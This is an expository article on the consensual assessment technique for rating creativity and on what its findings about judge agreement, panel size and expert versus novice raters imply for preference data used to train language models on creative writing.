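# Expert panels in creativity research and the rating of creative writing by AI models

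## How panels rate creative work, and how model writing is rated

The consensual assessment technique (CAT) measures creativity by averaging the ratings of several judges who know the field, such as poets for poetry. The judges rate the same set of works independently, each using their own sense of what is creative. The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the technique in 1982. In *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, Amabile and Pillemer (2012) reported that researchers had used it in hundreds of experiments on art, writing, music and practical problem-solving.

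AI developers now gather similar judgements. They show a reader two stories, record which one the reader prefers, and use thousands of these preferences to train a language model to write better. They face problems that creativity researchers have worked on for four decades: whom to ask, how many people to ask, and what to do when they disagree. The older research dealt mostly with poems, stories and collages by children and students, so some of its answers apply to machine-written prose better than others.

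### Amabile's definition

Amabile's 1982 paper counts a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". Appropriate observers are people familiar with the product's field. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, traces this wording to a practical problem. Amabile wanted to know how social surroundings affect creative work, which means comparing groups of people under different conditions. The tests then in use, notably the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, brought out differences between individuals, which make groups harder to compare. There was no accepted objective criterion to use instead, and Amabile suspected there might never be one.

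Psychologists defined a creative product conceptually as a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. Amabile kept this definition for building theory, but it fails as a rule for measurement because somebody still has to decide what is novel. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, point out that something can look very original to an outsider and pedestrian to someone who knows the field. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, observe that even the scoring of supposedly objective tests often rested on the test author's own intuition about creativity. Some earlier researchers had used judges, but most of them gave the judges a definition or trained them to agree, which makes it hard to know what the agreement means.

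The definition can look circular. Hennessey and colleagues accept that if appropriate judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, then it is. The result therefore depends heavily on which judges count as appropriate. Kaufman and Baer imagine a crowd of non-experts agreeing that *Twilight* is the best film of the millennium. Their agreement would be real but would tell us little about film. Kaufman and Baer argue that validity comes from the judges' standing as experts. That seems right but incomplete, because validity then depends entirely on the choice of judges, and the procedure includes no test for choosing them.

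### The procedure

A study starts by giving every participant the same task, which has to leave room for invention without requiring rare skill. Amabile's participants, for example, made paper collages or completed a five-line poem after being given the first line. Using the same first line narrows the range of poems and makes them easier to compare.

The researcher then recruits judges who are familiar with the field and have roughly equal experience in it. Amabile's group at first called these judges experts but later used the term more loosely. Adults and children of many backgrounds rated collages consistently, but physics or computer programming would need a much narrower pool of judges.

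The judges work independently, and the researcher gives them no training or rubric (a list of qualities to score). This is deliberate, because if the judges were coached, the coaching might explain their agreement. When uncoached judges agree, the likely explanation is the works themselves or knowledge that members of the field share.

Each judge reads the works in a different random order. If they all used the same order, they would all be tired by the last few poems, and the shared drop in their ratings would look like agreement. The judges rate the works relative to one another, because a class of thirteen-year-olds would all score at the bottom of the scale if compared with the greatest poems in the language. If nobody has used the task with CAT before, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it makes sense, aesthetic appeal. The researcher can then check whether the creativity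 ratings measured anything other than technical quality or how much the judges liked the work.

Finally, the researcher calculates the panel's reliability and, if it reaches about .70, averages or adds up the ratings of each work. All further analysis uses these averages or totals. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, found that researchers vary in how they carry out nearly every step and in how much of it they report, so a panel with the CAT label may not have followed this procedure.

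For two decades, researchers mostly applied CAT to works that people had made for an experiment, under one set of instructions. In 2004, *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, tested it on ordinary schoolwork. American eighth-graders had written the 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems for a wide variety of assignments, up to 30 in a single class. Thirteen judges (writers and editors, teachers of creative writing, and psychologists who study creativity) rated every piece on a six-point scale.

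Agreement was higher than in most earlier CAT studies, which Baer and colleagues attributed to the unusually wide range of ability in their sample. The result is encouraging for rating model writing, because users give language models many different prompts and somebody has to compare the responses. But judges agree more easily when works differ a lot, and two stories by the same model on the same prompt may differ very little, so judges may agree less about them.

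### Reliability, validity and the usual statistics

Suppose three judges rate four poems from 1 to 6. The figures are invented.

| Poem | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.7 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

Judge 2 is more severe than Judge 1 and rates every poem one point lower, so they put the poems in the same order. Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It is unaffected by this difference in severity, so the correlation between these two judges is exactly 1. The ratings of Judge 3, who likes poem C best, correlate only .30 with those of each of the other judges. The average of the three correlations, .53, is an estimate of single-judge reliability, meaning how closely one judge's ratings would match those of another judge from the same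 pool.

The average of a panel is more reliable than any one member, because individual quirks partly cancel. Amabile originally calculated by how much with the Spearman–Brown formula, in which $n$ is the number of judges and $r$ the mean correlation between them:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For the table this gives .77. Researchers now usually report coefficient alpha, which is very close (also .77 here). With ten judges and the same mean correlation of .53, the formula gives .92. The larger panel's average is more reliable, even though its judges agree with each other no more closely. So alphas from panels of three and thirty judges are not directly comparable, but single-judge reliabilities are.

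Kappa is for judgements that take the form of categories or choices. Four poems make six pairs, and judges 1 and 3 prefer the same poem in four of them. Tossing coins, they would have matched in about three. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.67 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.33$$

Judges 1 and 2 agree on every pair, for a kappa of 1. The mean kappa over all three pairings of judges is .56, but the same opinions give an alpha of .77. Anyone who compares psychology papers, which mostly report alpha, with machine-learning papers, which often report kappa or plain percentages, can easily conclude that one set of judges was much worse when it was not. Specialists also mix the scales. Baer and colleagues, for example, graded the correlations between their judges against bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch had published in 1977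 for categorical data.

Reliability in this sense means that another panel from the same pool would reproduce the result. None of the figures above show whether the ratings are valid, meaning that they measure creativity, because three judges who rated poems by length could also reach an alpha of .95.

### From preferences to a reward model

In mathematics and programming, *StoryAlign* (2026) notes, a rule-based checker can mark a model's answer correct or incorrect during training. No such checker exists for a short story, so developers use people's preferences instead.

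The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data by recording which of two texts a judge prefers, and fit a reward model to the data. Finally, they score the language model's writing with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. They ask for comparisons because it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

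A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it produces a single number $r$ for a text. The link between these numbers and a judge's choice is an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{judge prefers text 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two texts have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. If text 1 scores one point higher, there is a 73% chance that the judge prefers it, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so a preferred text only has to be judged better than the other one, and two bad stories can still form a usable pair. CAT ratings are relative in much the same way. Preference pairs also hold the task constant, as Amabile did, because both texts normally answer the same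 prompt.

The judgements themselves currently come from several places:

- Members of the public vote. On the website Arena, visitors compare answers from two models and pick one or declare a tie.
- Readers of online fiction leave upvotes. *LitBench* (2025) draws on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts.
- Paid workers compare texts to a developer's instructions, often through a specialist vendor. According to Lambert, professional workforces supply the data for the most popular models.
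- Hired writers and other experts judge smaller sets, such as the 48 stories in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues that *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) describes.
- Model judges, which are language models in the role of judge, do the same work cheaply. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), several models voted on pairs of stories, and the researchers kept only the pairs with high agreement.

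Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, had two language models rate 90 poems using a procedure based on CAT. The old concern about separating creativity from general liking also applies to model judges. In preliminary tests for *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge scored each text on 11 qualities in one pass. The scores largely moved together, which made it hard to tell a fluent but derivative text from a rough but original one.

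### Few judgements per pair, and what training does with them

A CAT researcher relies on the average of many ratings of each work, whereas a preference dataset often holds one to three judgements per pair. With the four poems, a developer who asked only judge 3 about B and C would record C as the better poem, and one who asked either of the other judges would record B. The panel's average favours B by a third of a point. A record of "B over C" looks the same as one of "A over D", even though all three judges prefer A to D and the averages differ by 3.7 points. Some developers do ask how strong a preference is, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training.

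A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random mistakes in single labels should partly cancel out, much as individual quirks do in a panel. But mistakes that most judges share do not cancel out, and neither do real differences of taste. If half the pool likes ornate prose and the other half likes it plain, the reward model may fit an average taste that none of the judges has. Lambert lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between judges as noise or as information.

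The ratings are also used differently. In CAT, researchers analyse the ratings, and the poems stay as they were. If the judges slightly favour longer poems, a comparison of two groups of students is still valid as long as both groups wrote at about the same length. When preference data has the same bias, the reward model will score longer writing higher, and training will then push the language model to write longer on every prompt. This is a realistic risk, since a preference for wordiness is among the biases that Lambert warns buyers of preference data about.

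This problem is known as over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Lambert recounts an early demonstration by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer came with gains on the other. This check can expose errors peculiar to one half of the data, but it can't detect a bias shared across the whole pool of judges, because that would have raised both scores together.

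Creative-writing research is open to the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) measures success with a model fitted to preferences that researchers derived from votes on human-written Reddit stories. The experiments therefore track how closely training approaches that model's standard. People did not judge the generated stories directly.

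## When expert judges agree, and how many are needed

Whether one to three judgements per pair are enough for preference data depends on how often one judge, or three, would pick the same text as a large panel of experts. CAT studies usually report coefficient alpha for the whole panel instead. Alpha tends to be high, but for poetry, at least, this does not mean that any one expert's judgements are a good guide to the rest of the panel's.

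### The agreement that researchers report

*The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) reports that researchers have mostly found inter-rater reliabilities between .70 and .90 for expert panels. In 1983 Amabile described 21 studies of collages, poems and stories, with reliabilities from .72 to .93, and Amabile's later work produced figures from .70 to .89. Amabile's panels averaged just over ten judges and ranged from two to 40. Since researchers treat .70 as the minimum, results from some panels that fell short may never have been published, so the real range probably extends lower.

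For writing, the most useful figures come from Baer and colleagues' study of eighth-graders' work. Their 13 judges reached an alpha of .940 for the stories, .957 for the personal narratives and .868 for the poems. The judges worked by post and did not discuss their ratings with anyone involved until all the ratings were in, so they had almost no chance to influence one another. The researchers encouraged each judge to sort a set into low, medium and high piles, then split each pile in two to get six levels. The students had picked the pieces as samples of their best writing, and the researchers took no more than four from any classroom.

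All 13 judges had evaluated creative writing by children of eighth-grade age before, so they knew what was usual and unusual for that age. The nearest equivalent for model writing would be a judge who has read enough of it to recognize its stock names, images and endings, which someone with a career in literature may not have done.

### From a panel's alpha to a single judge

The Spearman–Brown formula also works in reverse. If $r_k$ is the published alpha of a panel of $k$ judges, the single-judge reliability $r_1$ behind it is

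$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

Cseh and Jeffries quote a figure of .83 for ten poets who rated more than 200 poems. Putting this into the formula gives .83 / (10 − 9 × .83) = .83 / 2.53 ≈ .33. The panel's average is quite reliable, but the ratings of two of these poets would typically correlate at only about .33. The same calculation for the eighth-graders' work gives the other rows below.

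| Works | Judges | Alpha | Single-judge reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal narratives (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | .957 | .63 |
| Stories (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | .940 | .55 |
| Poems (Baer and colleagues) | 13 | .868 | .34 |
| Poems (quoted by Cseh and Jeffries) | 10 | .83 | .33 |

The alphas suggest that poems are only a little harder to judge than stories, but the reliability of a single judge is much lower for poems. A developer who wanted a reliability of .80 would need four judges for stories like these and eight for the poems. The two sets of poems gave almost the same result with different panels, which is mildly reassuring, but two panels are not many, and the same research group ran both studies.

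Larger panels also need much less agreement between judges to reach the .70 threshold. Two judges reach it only if their ratings correlate at .54. Ten judges need an average correlation of .19, and 40 need about .06, which is almost no agreement.

Baer and colleagues also drew three pairs of judges at random for each kind of writing and correlated their ratings. The correlations averaged .76 for stories, .79 for narratives and .66 for poems, all well above the values in the table. These pairs can't have been typical, because if every pair of judges had correlated .66 on the poems, the alpha for 13 judges would have been about .96, not .868. Three pairs are a small sample of the 78 possible among 13 judges, whereas the alphas use everyone's ratings, so the lower values in the table are safer to plan with.

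### How often one expert picks the consensus winner

Preference data records choices between works, so the useful figure for a small panel is the percentage of pairs it would put in the same order as the expert consensus. The consensus here is the average rating that a very large panel from the same pool would give.

A panel's reliability determines how closely its average rating follows the consensus. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study that collected human ratings of meaning, defines the reliability of the average of $k$ judges, $r_k$, as the expected correlation between the averages of two independent panels of that size. If the two averages have only the consensus in common, and each correlates $c$ with it, they correlate $c^2$ with each other. So $r_k = c^2$, and the average of $k$ judges correlates $\sqrt{r_k}$ with the consensus.

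The second step uses a standard result about normal distributions. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and correlate $\rho$, the chance that they put a random pair of works in the same order is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Together these give

$$P(\text{panel matches consensus}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{r_k}}{\pi}$$

A panel with zero reliability matches the consensus half the time, by chance, and a perfectly reliable one always matches it. The results for the ten poets follow.

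| Poets per pair | Reliability of their average | Pairs on which they match the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .33 | 69% |
| 3 | .59 | 78% |
| 5 | .71 | 82% |
| 10 | .83 | 86% |
| 20 | .91 | 90% |

These percentages are calculated from the published alpha, not observed in the poem study. The calculation assumes that the scores are roughly normal, the judges' errors are independent, and the pairs are drawn at random from the whole set of works.

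A single poet is therefore wrong about the consensus on roughly three pairs in ten. Adding two more poets removes nearly a third of those errors, but going from ten poets to twenty gains only about four points. Most of the errors fall on pairs where the consensus barely favours one poem, and mislabelling such a pair does less harm than preferring a terrible poem to a wonderful one.

Two individual poets agree with each other less often than either agrees with the consensus, because both make errors. Replacing $\sqrt{r_k}$ with $r_1$ in the formula gives 61% agreement, or a kappa of about .21. The same judges could therefore produce that kappa in a machine-learning paper and an alpha of .83 in a psychology paper.

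Each assumption can fail for real preference data. If judges share a bias, their errors are not independent, and the calculation would count the bias as part of the consensus. Developers also don't usually pair texts at random, since both texts normally answer the same prompt. Finally, the poets rated poems one at a time, while a judge who sees two texts side by side may notice differences that separate ratings would miss. That would make the table's estimates somewhat pessimistic, though it is hard to say by how much.

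### Similar works divide the same judges

Single-judge reliability is not a fixed property of a judge. It also depends on how much the works differ:

$$r_1 = \frac{\text{item variance}}{\text{item variance} + \text{error variance}}$$

Item variance measures how much consensus scores differ between works. Error variance measures how much individual ratings differ from the consensus. For the poets, $r_1$ is about a third, so the error variance is about twice the item variance.

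The same poets' ratings would be less reliable for a set of poems whose consensus scores were only half as spread out, even if the poets strayed from the consensus no more than before. Halving the spread cuts the variance to a quarter, so single-judge reliability would fall from 1/(1 + 2), or .33, to 0.25/(0.25 + 2), or .11. The alpha for ten poets would fall from .83 to .56, and it would take 40 poets to get back to .83. One poet would match the consensus on 61% of pairs.

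CAT instructions often tell judges to use the whole scale. This doesn't make the ratings more reliable, because stretching them enlarges the errors and the real differences by the same proportion.

Baer and colleagues used the same reasoning in reverse when they attributed their high alphas to an unusually wide range of work. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which college students each made three sculptures or other three-dimensional pieces. Both the students and their peers saw significant differences in creativity among each student's three works, but the ratings of three professional artists showed none. Three works by one student on similar tasks are a fair analogy for three responses by one language model. The evidence is weak, though, because a panel of three may have been too small to detect real differences.

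Experts are likely to find it hard to agree on two polished stories from similar models. Some eighth-graders leave their stories unfinished or write ones that can hardly be followed, and experts easily agree about such flaws. Current models nearly always produce fluent, complete stories, so experts must judge them mostly on voice, surprise and taste. Experts who agree well on student work could disagree about these qualities. None of the studies above measured the item variance of model stories, so the fall from .33 to .11 is an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate.

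The error variance may also change. In *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* (Dumas, Acar and colleagues, 2023), five trained judges rated 10,449 answers from 387 children to prompts such as a surprising way to use a backpack, with an alpha of .844. A statistical model accounted for 72% of the variation in the judges' disagreement. They disagreed more about wordier answers and about less original ones. This finding may not carry over to stories, because the answers were brief and the judges were trained. If it does, the long, competent and rather ordinary texts that language models often write would be among the hardest to label reliably.

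Even a panel with an excellent alpha can split badly over particular works. In the data behind *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?*, two teams of three teaching artists rated imaginary creatures that 872 eighth-graders had drawn and described. Reliability for the combined ratings was about .90 in both teams, but two judges gave 4 out of 5 to one student's creature, a book called Smile, and the third gave it 1. The paper objects that averaging treats such splits as noise, even though people can be expected to disagree about original work. When ratings are averaged, a piece that two judges love and one rejects will lose to a piece that all three find fairly good. A model trained on preference data averaged this way would gradually learn to avoid the first kind. That risk seems real, but a split between three judges is weak evidence of originality, since a confusing or lazy answer can produce one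 too.

### A field where agreement was hard to get

Graphic design is a useful test of CAT because the first attempts to apply it there went badly. *A CAT with caveats* (Jeffries, 2015) describes two pilot studies. In one, people designed a T-shirt graphic on the theme of hands, and in the other they used lettering to express a word visually. The reliabilities were .56 and .69, both below the usual threshold.

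Jeffries suspected that the works were too similar. Most of the lettering came from accomplished designers' own websites, where few people display their weaker work, and most of the T-shirts came from beginners. The judges also seemed to differ in how much they cared about technical finish, particularly when some designs were hand-drawn sketches and others were made on a computer.

In the main study, Jeffries kept the lettering task and replaced the T-shirt task with a simpler one, in which students placed two images side by side to make an interesting comparison. For each task, Jeffries used the students' course grades for creativity to choose 30 works, five from each of six levels. Sixteen professional designers with seven to 35 years of experience judged the works. For each task, eight of them received ordinary CAT instructions and eight were told to disregard technical execution and aesthetic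 appeal.

| Task | Instructions | Alpha | Single-judge reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering | Ordinary | .73 | .25 |
| Lettering | Disregard technique | .82 | .36 |
| Images | Ordinary | .75 | .27 |
| Images | Disregard technique | .80 | .33 |

All four alphas were above .70. The last column, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula, shows that these designers agreed about as much as the poets or a little less. Jeffries had deliberately chosen works that differed a lot, so designers rating an ordinary class's work, most of it near the middle of the range, would probably have agreed less.

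Judges told to disregard technique agreed more on both tasks, but with eight judges in each group the difference could be chance. Jeffries calls the differences slight and puts more weight on another result. The same 30 students did both tasks, and their scores on the two correlated .43 when judges were told to disregard technique, but only .11 under ordinary instructions. If both tasks draw on a common ability in graphic design, the scores measured that ability better when judges disregarded technique. With 30 students, though, both correlations are imprecise, and the gap between them could also be partly chance.

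The pilots and the main study differed in several ways, so the range of quality may not have caused the improvement. Still, the results show that a panel of real experts can miss the threshold when the researcher doesn't choose the works carefully. Composers did even worse when they rated children's music in Hickey's (2001) *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique for Rating the Creativity*.

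### Inconsistent practice, and the defence of the technique

Jeffries later joined Cseh in the wider critique of inconsistent CAT practice. In their examples, one study's experts had at least eight years of professional experience in product design, while another's had three years of university coursework. Panels ranged from two judges to 134, and rating scales from three points to ten. In one dataset, each judge appears to have made 3,564 ratings. There were hints in Amabile's early work that agreement declines as judges spend longer on the task, but Cseh and Jeffries knew of no CAT study that had tested how many works a person can compare at once.

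There is little guidance on panel size. Cseh and Jeffries quote one group of researchers who wrote, "One is clearly not enough; 20 seems like overkill". Another group recommended five to ten judges for most purposes. At the poets' level of agreement, that advice is reasonable, since panels of that size would have reliabilities of .71 to .83. For the narrower set of poems imagined above, their reliabilities would be only .38 to .56.

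Cseh and Jeffries also warn that adding judges can inflate consensus. They compare a panel of more than ten to a statistical test with a raised risk of a false positive. This seems half right, because a larger panel's average is more reliable, and its higher alpha is misleading only if it is read as closer agreement between individual judges.

Amabile advised using as many judges as it takes to reach acceptable agreement. But if judges agree even slightly more than chance, enough of them will always reach .70, so any researcher who can keep recruiting judges will meet the threshold. If agreement among appropriate judges is enough for validity, as Hennessey and colleagues hold, then even a faint shared preference for neat handwriting, averaged over enough judges, would count as a valid measure of creativity.

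In *Beyond subjective judgments*, Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018) observe that judges using the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) apply personal standards they usually don't state, so their agreement is the only way to assess how well the method works. Long, who reviewed the research with Jue Wang, found that most studies had examined the judges' consistency. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*, Long thinks relying on the technique for 40 years with so little attention to validity "seems like it could be dangerous".

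The technique's defenders had answered much of this before the critics wrote. Baer and McKool accept that experts do not agree completely, and say this is why the technique needs a group. They also limit their claim, since they find agreement strongest for what they call "everyday, garden-variety creativity". Their main argument is that no better standard exists. Nobel committees, for example, ask experts rather than score discoveries against a checklist. Baer and colleagues argue that if the experts in a field can't recognise creativity, no assessment of creativity in that field can mean anything.

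Jeffries finds a weakness in the comparison with prizes. Juries usually discuss the finalists and compromise before choosing a winner, whereas CAT judges never confer. Judging very good work may require discussion. If so, independent ratings would suit the best human or machine writing less well than they suit schoolchildren's poems.

Some evidence for the technique goes beyond agreement among judges. Baer and McKool report that experts' creativity ratings of collages correlated .81 with novel use of materials and only .13 with technical goodness, so the judges were not simply rewarding skill. But Jeffries notes that in Amabile's own studies, the correlation between creativity and technical goodness went as high as .77. Baer and colleagues also report that students' creativity scores were fairly stable when they wrote a second story or poem 11 months later.

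On the whole, the defence succeeds for the usual practice in CAT research, where the ratings of ten or so experts are averaged on works of varied quality. It gives much less support to a developer who collects one expert judgement per pair, because Baer and McKool rely on averaging across a group to deal with imperfect agreement.

### Setting the number of judges from a pilot

Since agreement varies so much with the works and the field, a rule such as "five to ten judges" is a poor substitute for measuring it. The alternative is to have several judges rate a small sample, estimate $r_1$, and work out how many judges the full project needs. For a target reliability $R$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

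$$k = \left\lceil \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{1-r_1}{r_1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The designers of *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawing by language models, used this method. They wanted a reliability of at least .75, which makes the first fraction equal to 3. Their pilot put 30 drawings through the full rating procedure, once for creativity and once for how recognisable the drawing was. They then took whichever question needed more judges and set a limit of 25 ratings per drawing.

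A target of .75 is also sensible for preference data. By the conversion above, it means matching the consensus on five pairs out of six. The poets would need a panel of six or seven to reach it, or about 24 if the poems were half as spread out in quality. A target of .90 means matching the consensus on roughly nine pairs in ten and requires three times as many judges.

For comparison, *PainterBench* cites a collection of 11,075 drawings by people. A single judge's creativity ratings there had a reliability of .39, and the typical drawing had eight ratings, which together have a reliability of .84. In *PainterBench*, the estimated reliability for creativity was .85, with a lower bound of .76.

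Small pilots estimate $r_1$ imprecisely. If five judges rate 30 stories and the estimate is .33, the usual 95% interval would run from about .18 to .53. Reaching a target of .75 could then take anywhere from three to 14 judges. A developer who plans for the middle of the interval has a good chance of having too few judges, so it is safer to plan for the lower end or run a larger pilot.

Developers who collect only choices can still use the method. If every pilot judge sees the same pairs, and two judges on average agree on a share $A$ of them, then under the earlier assumptions

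$$r_1 = \sin\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

If judges agree on 65% of pairs, $r_1$ is about .45, and four judges per pair would give a reliability of .75. If they agree on 55%, $r_1$ is about .16, and reaching .75 would take 17 judges per pair. A ten-point drop in raw agreement therefore roughly quadruples the cost of the labels.

The pilot should use the same models, prompts and way of forming pairs as the project. Mixing student stories with model stories in the pilot would increase item variance and make the judges look more reliable than they will be. The number of judges needed can change with the task, even within one project. *SCRIBE* needed about 14 judges per item to reach .90 when people rated items out of context, and between 25 and 29 when they rated them in context. *SCRIBE* also compared the averages of two separate groups of judges, which is a good check on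 the formula when there are enough judges to split.

The number of judges needed also depends on how the work is divided. In a CAT panel everyone rates everything, but in a large preference dataset each judge usually sees only a fraction of the pairs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined what happens when separate groups of judges each rate their own batch. Each group's habits then add variation, and for one dataset of toxicity ratings the best number of judges per item rose from 9 to 20. Pairwise choices avoid part of this problem, since a severe judge is severe to both texts, but they don't remove differences in taste. If one batch goes to three people who dislike ornate prose, every label in it will lean toward the plainer text, and reliability calculated within that batch will look excellent. Assigning judges to pairs at random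 across the whole dataset at least keeps one group's taste from deciding a whole batch.

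## How expert and novice judgements differ

Adding judges brings a panel's average closer to the consensus of the group they come from. Suppose a developer wants to know which poems poets would prefer but can only afford students. Recruiting more students will help only if students and poets would, on average, prefer the same poems. Two American studies tested whether such groups agree by having published writers and undergraduates rate the same works. Their average ratings matched fairly well for stories but hardly at all for poems.

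### The poem study and the story study

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, collected science-fiction haiku from 205 students at two universities. Each student had about ten minutes to write one poem of three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. The expert judges were ten published poets who had answered a notice on a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. The earlier estimates for poetry panels used these poets' alpha of .83. The novices were 106 students at California State University, San Bernardino, who took part for course credit and had not written any of the poems.

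Poets and students received the same instructions. As in Baer and colleagues' study of schoolwork, they first sorted the poems into low, medium and high groups, then rated them from 1 to 6, with roughly the same number of poems at each level.

The same 205 people also wrote short stories, again in ten minutes, under the title "2305" or "Execution". Two left the page blank. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) had ten published writers and 106 students rate the 203 stories from 1 to 10. Eight of the writers had a master's degree in creative writing or a doctorate in English, and all ten had experience reading student work.

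| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' mean rating | 3.09 | 4.50 |
| Students' mean rating | 4.47 | 4.79 |
| Alpha, ten experts | .83 | .92 |
| Alpha, all 106 students | .94 | .93 |
| Alpha, ten students (estimated) | .58 | .53 |
| Correlation between the groups' averages | .22 | .71 |

The student judges in the two studies had the same ages and the same ratio of men to women, so they were almost certainly the same people. The contrast between .22 and .71 is therefore more informative, because it can't come from one group of students being more careful or better read than the other. The expert panels are less comparable, since Kaufman and colleagues mention that the story writers had experience with student writing but don't mention this for the poets. Part of the contrast may come from a difference in that experience.

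Students' ratings can differ from experts' in three ways. One group can be more severe, giving lower ratings to everything. Students' ratings can also be noisier, meaning that individual students stray further from what students in general think. Finally, students in general can have a different standard from experts in general. Asking for choices instead of ratings removes differences in severity, and recruiting more students reduces noise, but neither brings students closer to the experts' standard.

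### Severity

The poets appeared to be much harsher than the students. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets had higher standards because they usually read much better poems. That is plausible, but the students' highest reported average for a poem is 6.88, on a scale that ended at 6. The researchers filled in missing ratings statistically, but at least three-quarters of each poem's ratings should have been real, so the filled-in ratings are unlikely to explain this figure.

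The spread of the ratings is also too wide. The reported alpha and standard deviation imply a variance of about 5.9 for the students' individual ratings. Ratings from 1 to 6 with a mean of 4.47 can have a variance of at most (6 − 4.47) × (4.47 − 1), or about 5.3, and only if every rating is a 1 or a 6.

The most likely explanation is that the students rated the poems on a longer scale, perhaps the ten-point scale of the story study. On a ten-point scale, their mean of 4.47 would be 39% of the way up, close to the 42% for the poets' mean of 3.09 on their own scale. The gap in severity would then disappear. The correlation of .22 would not change, because it doesn't depend on the length of either scale.

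For the stories, the gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. There is some evidence elsewhere that experts are harsher, such as a study cited by Cseh and Jeffries in which film critics gave substantially lower average scores than students did. But CAT is a poor way to measure severity, because a judge who followed the instruction to spread the poems evenly over six levels would average 3.5 however good or bad the poems were.

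### Noise

The student panel's alphas are high because it had 106 judges. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a single-judge reliability of .12 for students and .33 for poets on the poems, and .10 for students and .55 for writers on the stories. It would take 37 students to match the reliability of the ten poets, and 105 to match that of the ten story writers.

In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues returned to the story ratings and checked this with real panels. They drew ten students at random, calculated the alpha, and repeated the draw 100 times. The alphas averaged .53, as the formula had predicted, but ranged from .35 to .75. A researcher who recruits a single panel of ten students could therefore get a respectable alpha or a very low one purely by chance.

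Some of the published reliabilities are inconsistent. The 2013 paper reports an alpha of .99 for the full group of students, but if ten students average .53, then 106 should reach about .92, close to the .925 in the 2009 paper. An alpha of .99 would imply about .90 for ten. The poem study adjusts the poets' alpha from .832 to .804 to show what a panel of ten would achieve, although the panel already had ten poets. The calculations here use .832 and .925. Cseh and Jeffries quote .53 for ten students rating poems, but that figure is for stories.

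The published alphas and standard deviations help explain why the students were so much less reliable. They show how much of the spread in the story ratings came from differences between stories (item variance) and how much was error variance.

| Judges of the stories | Item variance | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Students | 0.5 | 4.2 |

The item variance was about six times as high for the writers as for the students. As a group, the students barely distinguished between stories that the writers thought very different. Individual students also strayed further from their group's consensus than individual writers did, but this difference was smaller.

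In a 2005 study by Lee, Lee and Youn, undergraduates and professional artists who worked in flower design rated flower designs. The study analysed the ratings using generalizability theory, which divides the variation in ratings by source, such as the works and the judges. Kaufman and Baer report that differences between the designs produced twice as much variance in the experts' ratings as in the novices', and that the experts differed less from one another.

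Novices may notice fewer of the differences that matter to experts, or disagree about which ones matter. Another possible explanation is that some of the students weren't paying attention. A student with 200 stories to rate for course credit has a reason to skim, and one who rates at random adds error and pulls every story's average toward the middle, which lowers the item variance. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters to developers because screening can remove careless judges but can't help careful ones notice more in a story.

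Novices are not always this inconsistent. Kaufman and colleagues mention an early study by Amabile in which 14 non-artists rated 20 collages with a reliability of .93. This is equivalent to about .49 for a single judge, nearly as high as for the professional writers rating stories. Amabile saw "no clear superiority of artists over nonartists in interjudge reliability" and thought that collages might be simple enough for most people to judge consistently. Cseh and Jeffries also cite a study of fashion illustrations in which three experts agreed with one another no more than three novices did, though a comparison of such small panels could easily miss a real difference.

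### A different standard

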